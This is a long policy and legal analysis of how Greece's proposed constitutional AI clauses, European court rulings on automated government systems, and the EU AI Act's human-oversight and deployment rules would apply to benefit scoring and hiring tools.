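Greece must hold its next parliamentary election by the summer of 2027, and Article 110 requires the new parliament to decide on the revision in its first session. Some constitutional scholars therefore think the process would end if that parliament could not form a government and dissolved at once, as has happened in Greece before. The government disagrees, citing a court ruling that such a "one-day parliament" does not count as a session, but that case concerned time limits for prosecuting a former minister.

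### A benefits system with nobody in charge

Suppose a Greek ministry starts using an AI system to score benefit applications for fraud risk and names nobody who can monitor the system or switch it off. The system flags a woman's application, and the ministry refuses her benefit.

She can already ask an administrative court to annul the refusal and make the ministry decide again, and she can claim damages if the ministry acted unlawfully. New Democracy's clause would let her also argue that the system does not serve her freedom. The ministry would reply that catching fraud serves the prosperity of society, which the same sentence mentions. Since the text does not rank the two aims, judges would probably leave the balance to the government. The lack of an overseer would help her case only if they decided that mitigating risks requires one.

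Under PASOK's wording, the lack of a human overseer could itself be a breach, so the person refused would not have to show that the system had treated her wrongly. But the proposal does not define "human oversight", so the ministry might formally comply by appointing a clerk to approve every refusal. The proposal also promises accountability without naming a forum in Bovens's sense.

Stopping the whole system is harder than winning back one benefit. If the ministry set it up by a general ministerial decision, people with a legitimate interest could ask the Council of State, Greece's highest administrative court, to annul that decision. If civil servants installed the software without a formal decision, there might be no legal act to annul. If parliament authorised the system by statute, every Greek court would have to refuse to apply the statute where it conflicted with the constitution,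 but the statute would normally remain in force. No Greek court could order parliament to pass an AI law.

Some less noticed proposals would probably affect this ministry more than the AI clause would. New Democracy wants to add transparency and accountability to Article 101, which governs public administration, so those principles would at least be addressed to somebody. PASOK wants a constitutional rule that no government decision with a cost to the budget takes legal effect until the government publishes it on Diavgeia, its transparency website. A ministry that buys a scoring system spends public money, so it would have to publish the purchase before it could take effect. However, the rule would not cover a system that existing staff built without a new budget decision, and it would not put anyone in charge of overseeing the systems a ministry buys.

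New Democracy has also proposed a way to check whether bills are constitutional before they become law. The president, the prime minister or a majority of all MPs could refer a bill to a special court, whose ruling would bind every other court. But if the special court approved a bill on the use of an AI system, later courts might be unable to reconsider that ruling once the system's error rates were known.

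Neither proposal goes as far as forbidding public bodies to start using such a system until a law has named its overseer and the minister who answers for it in parliament. A clause that did so would settle the woman's case in advance.

Since 2001, Article 25 has applied constitutional rights to relations between private parties where the rights are suited to them. A loan applicant could therefore try to use the AI clause against a bank, but would first have to persuade a court that the clause contains a right. This would be difficult with New Democracy's text and easier with PASOK's, which refers to AI systems in general and not only to the state's. Some Greek constitutional experts want the constitution to cover private companies. According to Newsday, they argue that AI must be legally required to serve democracy because the largest private platforms have enough data and power to escape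 effective public oversight.

### Guiding principles and enforceable rights

A person can ask a court to enforce a constitutional right, while a guiding principle sets goals for legislators and ministers. Some constitutions make the difference explicit. India's, for example, lists "directive principles" that the state must apply when it makes laws but that no court may enforce. The Greek constitution has no general rule of this kind, so whether a clause is enforceable depends largely on how judges interpret it.

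Greek courts have treated similar provisions quite differently. The constitution makes housing for homeless people a matter of special care for the state, but a homeless person cannot use that provision to obtain a home from a court. The 1975 provision on environmental protection also began as a duty of the state, and the Council of State enforced it long before parliament added the words "a right of every person" in 2001. In 1994 it annulled approvals for diverting the Acheloos river because the government had not assessed the environmental effects of the works as a whole. The judges relied on environmental legislation as well as the constitution, but the broadly worded constitutional duty helped produce a requirement to study a project before building it.

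The AI clause could develop in the same way, since a court can annul a ministry's decision much more easily than it can provide homes. But the 1975 provision named the state and required it to take preventive measures, while New Democracy's sentence does neither. It is best read as guidance for legislators that a bold court might turn into something more. PASOK's guarantees are closer to a right, though the drafters would still have to specify who can invoke them and against whom.

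### Is the constitution the right place?

The main attraction of putting limits on government power in a constitution is that governments cannot easily remove them. Greece's Law 4961 of 2022 is already more specific than either proposal. It allows public bodies to use AI in decisions that affect people's rights only where a specific law provides for it with safeguards, and it requires an impact assessment before the system starts operating. An ordinary majority could repeal the law. A constitutional clause could prevent that, but only if it were precise enough for a court to find that the repeal breached it.

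Evripidis Stylianidis, who led for New Democracy on the revision and has a doctorate in constitutional law, describes the changes as a long-term guardrail on the use of AI. In the July debate recorded by Βουλή των Ελλήνων, Kyriakos Pierrakakis, the finance minister, responded to the worry that the wording would become obsolete. He argued that the constitution cannot predict the technology of 2040 or 2050, but it can rank the country's values and establish that technology serves people. A sentence this general is unlikely to go out of date, but it settles very few disputes and does not even rank the two values it mentions.

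More detailed wording would be hard to correct if it were badly drafted, because the constitution forbids a new revision within five years of the last one. If "human oversight in AI systems" covered every system, it would apply to a ministry's spam filter as well as to its fraud model. The obvious solution is to put the basic duty in the constitution and leave the list of systems to a statute, although a parliamentary majority opposed to the duty could then shorten the list.

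Konstantinos Komaitis, who works on digital governance at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns in To Vima that a vague reference to AI would be "hollow symbolism". He wants enforceable obligations that would give people affected by a decision a meaningful way to challenge it and keep humans legally and politically responsible for what automated systems decide. Independent bodies would scrutinise the systems used in government, and parliament could review decisions that AI had influenced. He does not specify in this list whether any of the scrutiny must come before deployment.

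Evangelos Venizelos, a professor of constitutional law and former leader of PASOK, wrote in February 2026 that reducing the constitutional revision to a petty party publicity game would devalue the country's institutions more than anything else. Stylianidis quoted this against PASOK in the July debate, but the criticism could equally apply to New Democracy. According to Xanthopoulos, its majority on the parliamentary committee cut the time for discussion from two months to about five weeks in the middle of summer.

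EU law further limits what a Greek clause could achieve. The AI Act already contains human oversight rules for many benefits systems, and the EU's Court of Justice holds that EU law overrides even national constitutions. Greece could not use its constitution to lower those standards, and it might have trouble imposing stricter ones on companies that sell across the Union. A clause would be most useful if the EU weakened or postponed its own rules, because it would still bind Greek ministries. Even then, a claimant might not need it, because courts elsewhere in Europe have restricted automated systems under older rights such as privacy.

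### Chile and Bangladesh

Chile has adopted wording similar to New Democracy's, but for technology in general rather than AI. A 2021 amendment to its constitution provides that scientific and technological development must be at the service of people, and tells legislators to protect brain activity in particular. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then sued Emotiv, an American company whose headset had recorded his brain signals. In 2023 the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to check the device. The amendment helped Girardi win against a private company, but it had an advantage over the Greek text because Chile added it to the existing right to physical and psychological integrity, which people can enforce through a fast court procedure.

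In Bangladesh the idea has come from academics. After the uprising of August 2024, the interim government set up a commission to reform the constitution, and Ahmad and Islam (2025), in *Embedding AI in the Constitution of Bangladesh*, urged it to cover AI in its reforms. They argue that ordinary laws on technology and crime lack the authority and continuity to deal with a shift of power towards algorithms, and that constitutional rules would be more durable, override other laws and have greater legitimacy. These rules would apply accountability, transparency and equality to the design and deployment of systems that exercise public or "quasi-public" power, which could include those of powerful companies.

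Ahmad and Islam's plan is more ambitious than either Greek proposal and clearer about deployment. But they also suggest that the history of rights may support giving constitutional rights to AI itself. That would conflict with the rest of their plan, because a ministry accused of using a harmful system could then argue that the court had to respect the system's rights as well as the claimant's.

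## What European courts have drawn from existing constitutional rights

European judges have restricted automated systems under rights that don't mention AI or algorithms. Between 2018 and 2023, French, Dutch, German and EU courts ruled on algorithmic administrative decisions, a welfare-fraud system, police data analysis and the screening of air passengers. None banned automation outright. The courts mostly examined the laws that authorised the systems rather than the software, so they could sometimes intervene before anyone had used a system.

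### France: a secret algorithm may not decide alone

In May 2018 a group of French senators challenged a bill that adapted national law to the GDPR, the EU's general law on personal data. One provision allowed public bodies to make decisions about individuals using only an algorithm. The senators objected that officials would stop judging people's circumstances for themselves, and that if the algorithm was self-learning, the administration would not know which rules had produced a decision. They relied on the guarantee of rights in the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man and on Article 21 of the constitution, which gives the prime minister the power to make regulations.

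France's Constitutional Council can review a bill before it becomes law. In *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018), it upheld a provision allowing agencies to base decisions about individuals solely on an algorithm, because the algorithm would only apply rules and criteria that officials had set in advance. The bill also contained safeguards. An agency must state in its decision that it used an algorithm and, if the person affected asks, explain the algorithm's main features. If that person appeals to the agency, it must reconsider the case without relying on the algorithm alone. An agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that processes sensitive data, such as a person's health, religion or ethnic origin.

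The Council concluded that if an agency cannot reveal how an algorithm works without breaching a legally protected secret, it may not base a decision solely on that algorithm. A ministry that fears disclosure would help fraudsters can therefore keep its scoring model secret, but an official must then take part in the decision.

An agency must also control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to people, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their cases. The Council therefore excluded algorithms that can revise their own rules without the agency's control and validation. This exclusion does not cover all machine learning. A trained model does not revise its own rules if officials validate it and nobody changes it without a new check. The agency may find it harder to explain the model's individual results in detail.

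Both exclusions apply only when the algorithm is the sole basis for the decision. An agency could avoid them by having an official approve each result, and the Council did not specify how much thought that official must give to the case.

### The Netherlands: SyRI

SyRI was a Dutch government instrument for finding people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax administration and other bodies could ask the social affairs minister to link their files on the residents of an area. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property and housing records. A model gave points for each risk indicator, and less probable indicators received more points. If someone's score passed a threshold, government analysts checked for false positives before the minister issued a "risk report". The participating bodies could then investigate that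 person.

Dutch courts cannot test an act of parliament against the Dutch constitution but can refuse to apply one that conflicts with a human rights treaty. A coalition of civil rights groups, joined by the trade union confederation FNV, therefore relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) accepts that fraud was a serious enough problem to justify some interference with privacy. The government lost because of how it set up the system. It kept the model and its indicators secret, arguing that people would otherwise adjust their behaviour. It told the judges that SyRI was only a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, but gave them no way to check this. People who were the subject of a risk report could not contest it effectively,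 and the law did not require anyone to tell them about it.

Secrecy also made it impossible to check for discrimination. The government had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and the court saw a risk that the model would make links based on poverty or an immigrant background. The analysts' search for false positives did not remove this risk, because outsiders could not see how they made the final selection.

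The judges also criticised how projects began. Each participating body decided for itself whether its data were necessary, and no independent body reviewed a whole project in advance. The steering group that advised the minister consisted of representatives of organisations with an interest in catching fraud, and its advice was not binding. The state had assessed the data protection impact of the legislation but not of the five individual projects. More careful checking of each risk report would not have answered these criticisms, because they concern the decision to deploy the system.

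The Hague District Court ruled that the provisions on SyRI were not binding on the organisations that won the case and the people whose interests they represented. It refused to order disclosure of the risk models or destruction of all the data. The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. Since the court accepted risk profiling in principle, a new law with more openness and independent prior review might have survived.

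### Germany: parliament must set the limits

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, an analysis platform made by the American company Palantir, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. Hesse's parliament passed a law specifically for the platform in 2018. Officers could use it to search across police databases and find connections between people, groups and objects. In December 2022, 2,099 people had access to it. Police used it in about 14,000 cases a year, about 12,000 of them to prevent future crimes rather than avert an existing danger. Hamburg passed a similar law in 2019 but had not used it.

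Hesse argued that valuable warnings went unnoticed when databases were separate, and pointed to the murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU, during which authorities had not shared information properly. But its platform also included records about witnesses, people who had reported crimes and people involved in traffic accidents. At the hearing, the interior ministry said that nobody in these records was "uninvolved" in the police sense.

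The complainants in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) relied on the right to informational self-determination, broadly a person's right to decide how others use information about them. The judgment treats automated analysis as a separate interference with this right because it can produce new knowledge about people from data that police already hold. Whether the interference is proportionate depends on how much data the police may use and what they may do with it. For the most intrusive analysis, police need specific facts that point to an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty. If the software finds only what officers could realistically have found more slowly by hand, respecting the purposes for which police collected the data may be enough.

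A legislature that wants police to analyse data before there is an identifiable danger must limit the data and methods itself. Its statute must specify which datasets may enter the platform, or at least provide for published criteria, and must set basic limits on automation and expressly exclude self-learning systems. Police cannot make up for a vague law by configuring their software cautiously. The legislature may leave technical details to the administration, provided that the administration documents and publishes its rules. The court insists on publication because people seldom learn that police have analysed their data, so they rarely sue, and judges get few chances to clarify vague provisions.

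In its summary, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the court explained that it had to judge what the laws allowed, even if the technology did not yet exist. Both laws were broad enough to permit AI that predicts how dangerous a person is. The court could therefore strike down Hamburg's provision on crime prevention before anyone had used it. It let Hesse keep its equivalent until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under strict conditions that included a written justification for every analysis. Both states kept their powers to avert an existing danger. The court did not review the procedural safeguards for self-learning systems, because the complainants had not argued that point sufficiently.

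This principle makes legislators answer for part of the deployment decision. Hesse's police could buy hessenDATA without a specific law, but a legislature that must name the datasets and methods has to defend its choices in public. Legislators may still do this badly. In *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, Bergemann and Kinz (2026) find it hard to understand why legislators have made so little use of the court's detailed guidance, especially on limiting the datasets. In *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, Botta (2026) argues that merging police files into a permanent pool is a serious interference even before any analysis runs, and that the laws allowing it are unconstitutional because they set no storage periods or thresholds.

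Federal and state legislators have responded to the judgment with varying rules, two of which already face constitutional complaints (Bäuerle 2026, *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*). Draft laws would give similar powers to the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. Rohrbach (2026) objects in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* that these drafts leave open important questions about human control, discrimination and effective legal protection.

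Even under a precise statute, a minister may be unable to answer for the software. Nicklas (2026), in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht*, points out that a government has to know what its agencies' systems do before it can account for them to parliament, and warns that political responsibility may become empty without that knowledge. By his argument, a ministry would have to obtain enough information about the software from a supplier such as Palantir before signing the contract, because it has less bargaining power afterwards.

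### The European Union: a person must check every match

Airlines send European governments the booking records of passengers flying into and out of the Union. Under a 2016 directive, a unit in each member state compares the records with databases and with criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's version of this system before the Belgian Constitutional Court. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, among other questions, whether the directive respected the rights to privacy and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

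In June 2022 the judges upheld the directive but interpreted it restrictively. The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, so governments may not use self-learning systems that change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The court added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged a passenger. Individual review would then be pointless, and the passenger might lose the right to an effective remedy in court. The ban as worded covers systems that change themselves, but the concern about opacity would also count against a fixed model whose results nobody can explain, so whether the ruling allows such models is open to argument.

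An official must review every match individually before the unit passes it on. In 2018 and 2019, such reviews found that at least five in six automated matches were wrong. The Court of Justice requires clear rules and objective criteria for the reviewers, who must also check for discrimination. If a reviewer disagrees with the automated result, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion. The authorities need not show passengers the criteria used in the automated assessment during the administrative procedure, but passengers must be able to understand how those criteria work well enough to decide whether to sue. A court hearing the case must be able to examine the criteria.

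The ruling also bars governments from screening passengers on all flights within the Union unless there is a real terrorist threat, and from keeping everyone's records for five years regardless of risk. Belgium had let its passenger unit approve the disclosure of full records after six months, when identifying details are normally masked. The judges instead required approval by a court or an independent authority, because a later check cannot prevent unjustified access. That reasoning could also support requiring independent approval of a whole system, but the judges applied it only to requests for passengers' data.

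### What the rulings require

| Court | Legal basis | Intelligibility | Human control | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Council, France | The algorithm applies existing law and preset criteria | A detailed explanation for the person affected | Reconsideration on appeal, and control over changes to the algorithm | No sensitive data in decisions by algorithm alone |
| Hague District Court, Netherlands | The court did not decide whether the law was clear enough | Insight into the model, or other safeguards to compensate | A check for false positives was insufficient | A fair balance between fighting fraud and privacy |
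| Federal Constitutional Court, Germany | The legislature sets the basic limits on data and methods | Published rules and written reasons for using the data | Effective oversight, with special safeguards for self-learning systems | Stronger grounds for more intrusive analysis |
| Court of Justice, European Union | Clear rules and preset criteria | Enough understanding to decide whether to sue | Individual review of every match | Only what is strictly necessary against terrorism and serious crime |

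The courts disagree most about when a person has to step in. French law can let an algorithm decide first and involve an official only if someone appeals, which does not help people who do not realise that the decision is wrong. The passenger ruling requires an official to step in before any adverse decision. That protects people who would never appeal, but it takes more staff and depends on reviewers being willing to reject the machine's result. The stricter rule makes sense where a false match could lead to a police investigation. The French arrangement may be adequate for a routine benefit calculation under clear rules if the agency explains its decisions well.

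Most of this protection came after the systems were already in use. SyRI and its precursors had been used for more than a decade, and Hesse's police had used their platform for over five years. The French decision and the Hamburg part of the German decision came earlier because judges could review a law before anyone relied on it. None of the four courts required a government to defend each new system before an independent body, although the Hague judges counted the lack of such a review against SyRI.

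A more recent Spanish ruling goes further on disclosure than the Dutch one. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio, a transparency organisation, the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. The government had argued that disclosure would endanger its intellectual property and public security, but the judges gave considerable weight to the constitutional basis of public access to information. However, the program had remained in use since Civio first asked for the code in 2018.

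### Houston's teachers and private companies

An American federal court reached a result similar to the French one by different reasoning. Houston's school district rated its teachers with software that estimated how much each had improved pupils' test scores, and it used the ratings in dismissals. The software company treated its method as a trade secret, so teachers could not check their scores. The district also did not promptly correct known mistakes, because recalculating one teacher's score could change everyone else's.

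In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the judge allowed the teachers' procedural due process claim to go to trial. Their contracts gave them a property interest in their jobs, and they had no meaningful way to verify the scores that put them at risk of dismissal. The judge thought the proper remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the company's trade secrets intact. The parties settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

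The case did not concern whether a legislature had authorised the software or limited its use. American due process also requires a threatened loss of life, liberty or property, so it would usually give little protection to someone whom police software had merely flagged. German law treats the analysis itself as an interference with the person's rights, even if nothing further happens to them.

All these rulings concern public bodies, while companies' duties come mainly from legislation. The Court of Justice applied the GDPR to credit scores in its SCHUFA ruling, and applied it again in February 2025 in the case of an Austrian customer. A mobile phone company had refused the customer a contract after an automated credit check, and the court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result. That right helps a customer contest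 a refusal, but it does not require the company to justify its choice of scoring system before using it.

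## The EU AI Act: human oversight as a condition of sale and use

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on private companies before they sell or use certain systems. EU legislators adopted it in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed most of the rules described here. The postponed rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products such as medical devices.

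Suppose a software company builds a tool that reads job applications, scores each applicant and gives recruiters a ranked list. A supermarket chain buys it to hire shop staff. The software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. Most of the duties fall on the software company, which largely checks its own compliance.

### Is the tool high-risk?

The Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. A stand-alone system is high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas. In employment, for example, the list includes systems for recruiting people, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. A system's purpose is the one its provider states in the instructions, sales material and technical documents.

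*Article 6*, in the European Commission's online edition, exempts a system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work, detect departures from past decision patterns without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. Software that converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify, but the ranking tool would not, because the exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Profiling includes automatically evaluating someone's likely performance at work.

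The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that the Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, so having it cannot take a system out of that category. Human involvement can only help to show that the system's task is narrow or preparatory. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* concludes that a hiring tool may be high-risk even if a recruiter formally makes the final decision. The provider also could not avoid the high-risk classification by splitting the tool into one module that extracts skills and another that sorts people, because the Commission would assess the linked modules together.

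A recruiter might instead paste the CVs into a general-purpose assistant. Under the European Commission's draft, an assistant marketed for almost any task counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising promotes the assistant for it. If the provider did exclude high-risk uses, an employer who adapts the assistant to rank applicants may take on the provider's duties.

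The provider classifies its own system. If it claims the exemption, it must write down its reasons before the sale, register the system and show the reasons to the authorities on request. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) notes that the reasons must include why the system does not profile people. An authority may not discover a wrong classification until it asks for the written reasons.

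The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what Article 6 means. The Commission was supposed to issue them by 2 February 2026 but published the draft in May. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

### What the software company does before the sale

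Article 9 requires the provider to identify and reduce the tool's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to test the tool against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. For a ranking tool, the main risk is discrimination. If the company trains it on past hiring decisions, the tool may learn to mark down people with career gaps, who are more often women. The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as recruiters who never look beyond the first page of the list.

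The provider then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act sets no maximum error rate and no limit on how far the tool's results may differ between men and women. Other articles require the provider to examine its training data for bias, prepare technical documentation, design the system to keep logs, and write instructions for the deployer that cover accuracy and known risks.

The company might want to try the tool on real applicants before selling it. Article 60 allows this with the approval of the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI systems on the market. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may go ahead, unless national law requires explicit approval. The trial can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Applicants must consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the tool's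 predictions. These rules are a sensible answer to the problem of endless pilots. However, the trial is optional, and a company that skips it can sell the finished tool without anyone's approval.

### Article 14, clause by clause

*Article 14*, which the European Commission publishes as amended, sets out the oversight requirement in five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse.

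Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the software company could make the tool hide its scores until a recruiter has read the application, or tell employers to have recruiters read applications first. Giving the instruction is cheaper, but a busy employer can ignore it much more easily.

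Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act does not prescribe particular features, so the last column gives only examples.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What the ranking tool might offer |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | Error rates for each type of job, and a warning if one group's scores suddenly fall |
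| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | A reminder that the tool often misjudges unusual careers |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of whether a score of 80 is a probability or a position in the list |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to move an applicant up the list or turn the ranking off |
| 4(e) | Intervene or stop the system so that it halts safely | A stop button that also holds back automatic rejection emails |

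When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, paragraph 5 requires at least two competent people to confirm each match. Legislators who consider this requirement disproportionate can waive it for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. The requirement does not apply to hiring.

Experiments with human overseers show that being aware of automation bias is far from enough to resist it. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively" but does not define effectiveness or specify how to measure it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) sets out a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how well oversight works. For a tool that ranks job applicants, an inspector with a checklist would look for an override button, while an experimenter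 could add some applicants ranked too low and count how many the recruiters notice and move up. The experiment would provide far more information about the tool, but it would have to involve the employer's staff and working conditions, which the provider does not control.

### The company certifies its own tool

Before selling the tool, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure to show that the system meets the requirements. An independent body carries out the assessment for many medical devices and some biometric systems. For hiring tools, and for every other area of Annex III except biometrics, the provider does it alone, and no authority has to read the documentation before the tool is sold. The provider checks its own documentation and quality management, signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database.

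There is a good case for self-assessment, because thousands of systems may be high-risk, few auditors know how to examine them, and waiting for certificates would delay good tools along with bad ones. The EU also lets companies certify most toys themselves, but toy makers can follow detailed published standards. A company that builds a ranking tool must largely decide for itself how much bias is acceptable and how good the oversight has to be.

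The Act requires a good deal of paperwork, of which the public sees a small part.

| Document | Who prepares or keeps it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including risk management | Provider | Authorities, on request |
| Declaration of conformity | Provider | Anyone, in the EU database |
| Instructions for use | Provider | Deployers, and anyone through the database, except for police and migration systems |
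| Full reasons for claiming an exemption | Provider | Authorities, on request |
| Logs | Provider and deployer | Authorities, on request |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies and some private deployers | The market surveillance authority; anyone can read a summary if the deployer is a public authority |

In November 2025 the Commission proposed ending registration for systems whose providers claim the exemption. According to the law firm Cooley, Parliament and the member states rejected this and kept a simplified registration. Regulation 2026/1744 describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Yet it deletes from the form the list of countries where the provider sells the system and the short summary of why the provider considers it exempt. The public can still see which of the four conditions a provider relies on, but not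 its argument, so a journalist or trade union that suspects a hiring tool is misclassified will have less information to check.

The database also does not list private employers that use a system, so someone could look up the ranking tool and read its instructions without learning that the supermarket chain had bought it.

### The supermarket's overseers

*Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the supermarket chain to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The chain must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can ask the chain to explain the tool's role and the main reasons for the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR separately restricts decisions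 made by automation alone.

The chain can still decide how to organise its own staff. Suppose 3,000 people apply and a proper review takes two minutes per application, or 100 hours in total. A recruiter with one eight-hour day would have less than ten seconds for each. An authority could decide that "necessary support" includes enough time, but the Act sets no minimum.

The chain may not need to review every application, because the Act allows the overseer to work as what Baum and Laux call a switch rather than a gate. A recruiter could monitor the tool and intervene when something looks wrong, and many applicants would then be rejected without a person reading their applications. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 entitles an applicant to meaningful human review.

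The 2026 amendments did not change Article 26 but weakened a broader duty to train staff. Employers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among staff who use AI. They now have to take measures to support it, but need not guarantee any particular level. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that the stricter requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems still applies.

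If the chain has reason to believe that the tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority. This is a strong duty, but the chain has to notice the problem first. A chain that sees only its own applicants may miss a pattern that is obvious across fifty employers. The provider is better placed to find such a pattern because the Act requires it to collect evidence about how its system performs after sale.

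### An impact assessment for some employers

Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital that uses an AI tool to hire nurses must therefore do the assessment, while a supermarket chain that uses the same tool to hire staff is exempt.

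The hospital must describe how and how often it will use the tool, who is likely to be affected, and what harm they might suffer. It must explain how it will arrange human oversight and what it will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority. As a public authority, it also has to register its use of the tool and put a summary of the assessment in the database.

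The Act comes closest here to making an employer account for its decision to deploy a system. But the hospital does not have to explain why it wants the tool or what alternatives it considered, or wait for the authority's approval. The 2026 amendments let deployers refer to, or copy from, the data protection impact assessment they may already have written under the GDPR. This avoids duplicate work, though an assessment of personal data use may barely cover, for example, whether nurses trained abroad get a fair chance.

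The exemption for most private employers spares small businesses the paperwork, but it also covers a supermarket chain that may be the largest employer in several towns. A threshold based on the number of applicants would have exempted small businesses without exempting the chain.

### Who can stop it, and what a breach costs

An overseer can stop the tool while it is in use, and the employer can stop using it. If the tool does not meet the Act's requirements, the provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the provider fails to act, the market surveillance authority can restrict the tool or take it off the market. The authority can also order measures against a system that meets all the requirements but still endangers people's rights. Applicants can complain to the authority, but the Act gives them no right to have the tool stopped.

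If the ranking tool runs on a general-purpose model made by the same company or corporate group, Regulation 2026/1744 in most cases makes the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that handles AI, its only supervisor. The office can inspect premises in the Union, demand access to systems, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It must publish its decisions on breaches and name the companies. A national authority that suspects a problem can ask the office to act, and the office must answer within four months. Central supervision makes sense for a handful of very large developers, although a national labour inspector may know more about hiring.

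Providers and deployers that breach their main duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a chain with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the 2026 amendments extend this concession to "small mid-caps". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines these as companies that have outgrown the small-business rules but have fewer than 750 employees and either an annual turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. If the software company has 500 employees and a turnover of €100 million, the amendments reduce its maximum fine from €15 million to €3 million.

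The Act's list of breaches subject to this ceiling does not include Article 27, so member states set the penalties for skipping an impact assessment. Each state also decides whether and how far to fine public authorities. A public hospital might therefore face no fine for failing to write a required assessment.

### Why the duties start in December 2027

The high-risk rules for hiring tools were due to apply on 2 August 2026 but were postponed. Regulation 2026/1744 attributes the postponement to late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up their authorities, and says both would have made compliance much more expensive. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement.

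The Commission asked the European standards organisations for these standards in May 2023. The organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The rest, including the one on human oversight, were still in development.

In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European businesses, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. That November, more than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions urged the Commission to abandon its wider plan to loosen digital laws. The EU's data protection authorities said in January 2026 that they understood the reasons for a delay but worried about its effect on fundamental rights. They asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency.

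Their suggestion was good. A provider can fairly object to certifying its oversight features before the standard exists, but an employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that software ranks them, or to put a competent person in charge of it. Legislators could have let the employer's duties start in 2026.

The treatment of older systems may matter more than the 16-month delay. The high-risk rules will not apply to a system already on the market on 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers the "type and model" rather than each copy. If the software company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can sell the same design to new employers in 2029 without a conformity assessment. The exemption also covers "operators", which include deployers under the Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to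 the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The supermarket chain would therefore not have to appoint overseers for the system either.

This rewards companies for launching early and leaving the design alone, even where a redesign would reduce bias. Machine learning tools tend to change, so many will eventually lose the exemption. But legislators have not said whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

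### Agents that act faster than their overseers

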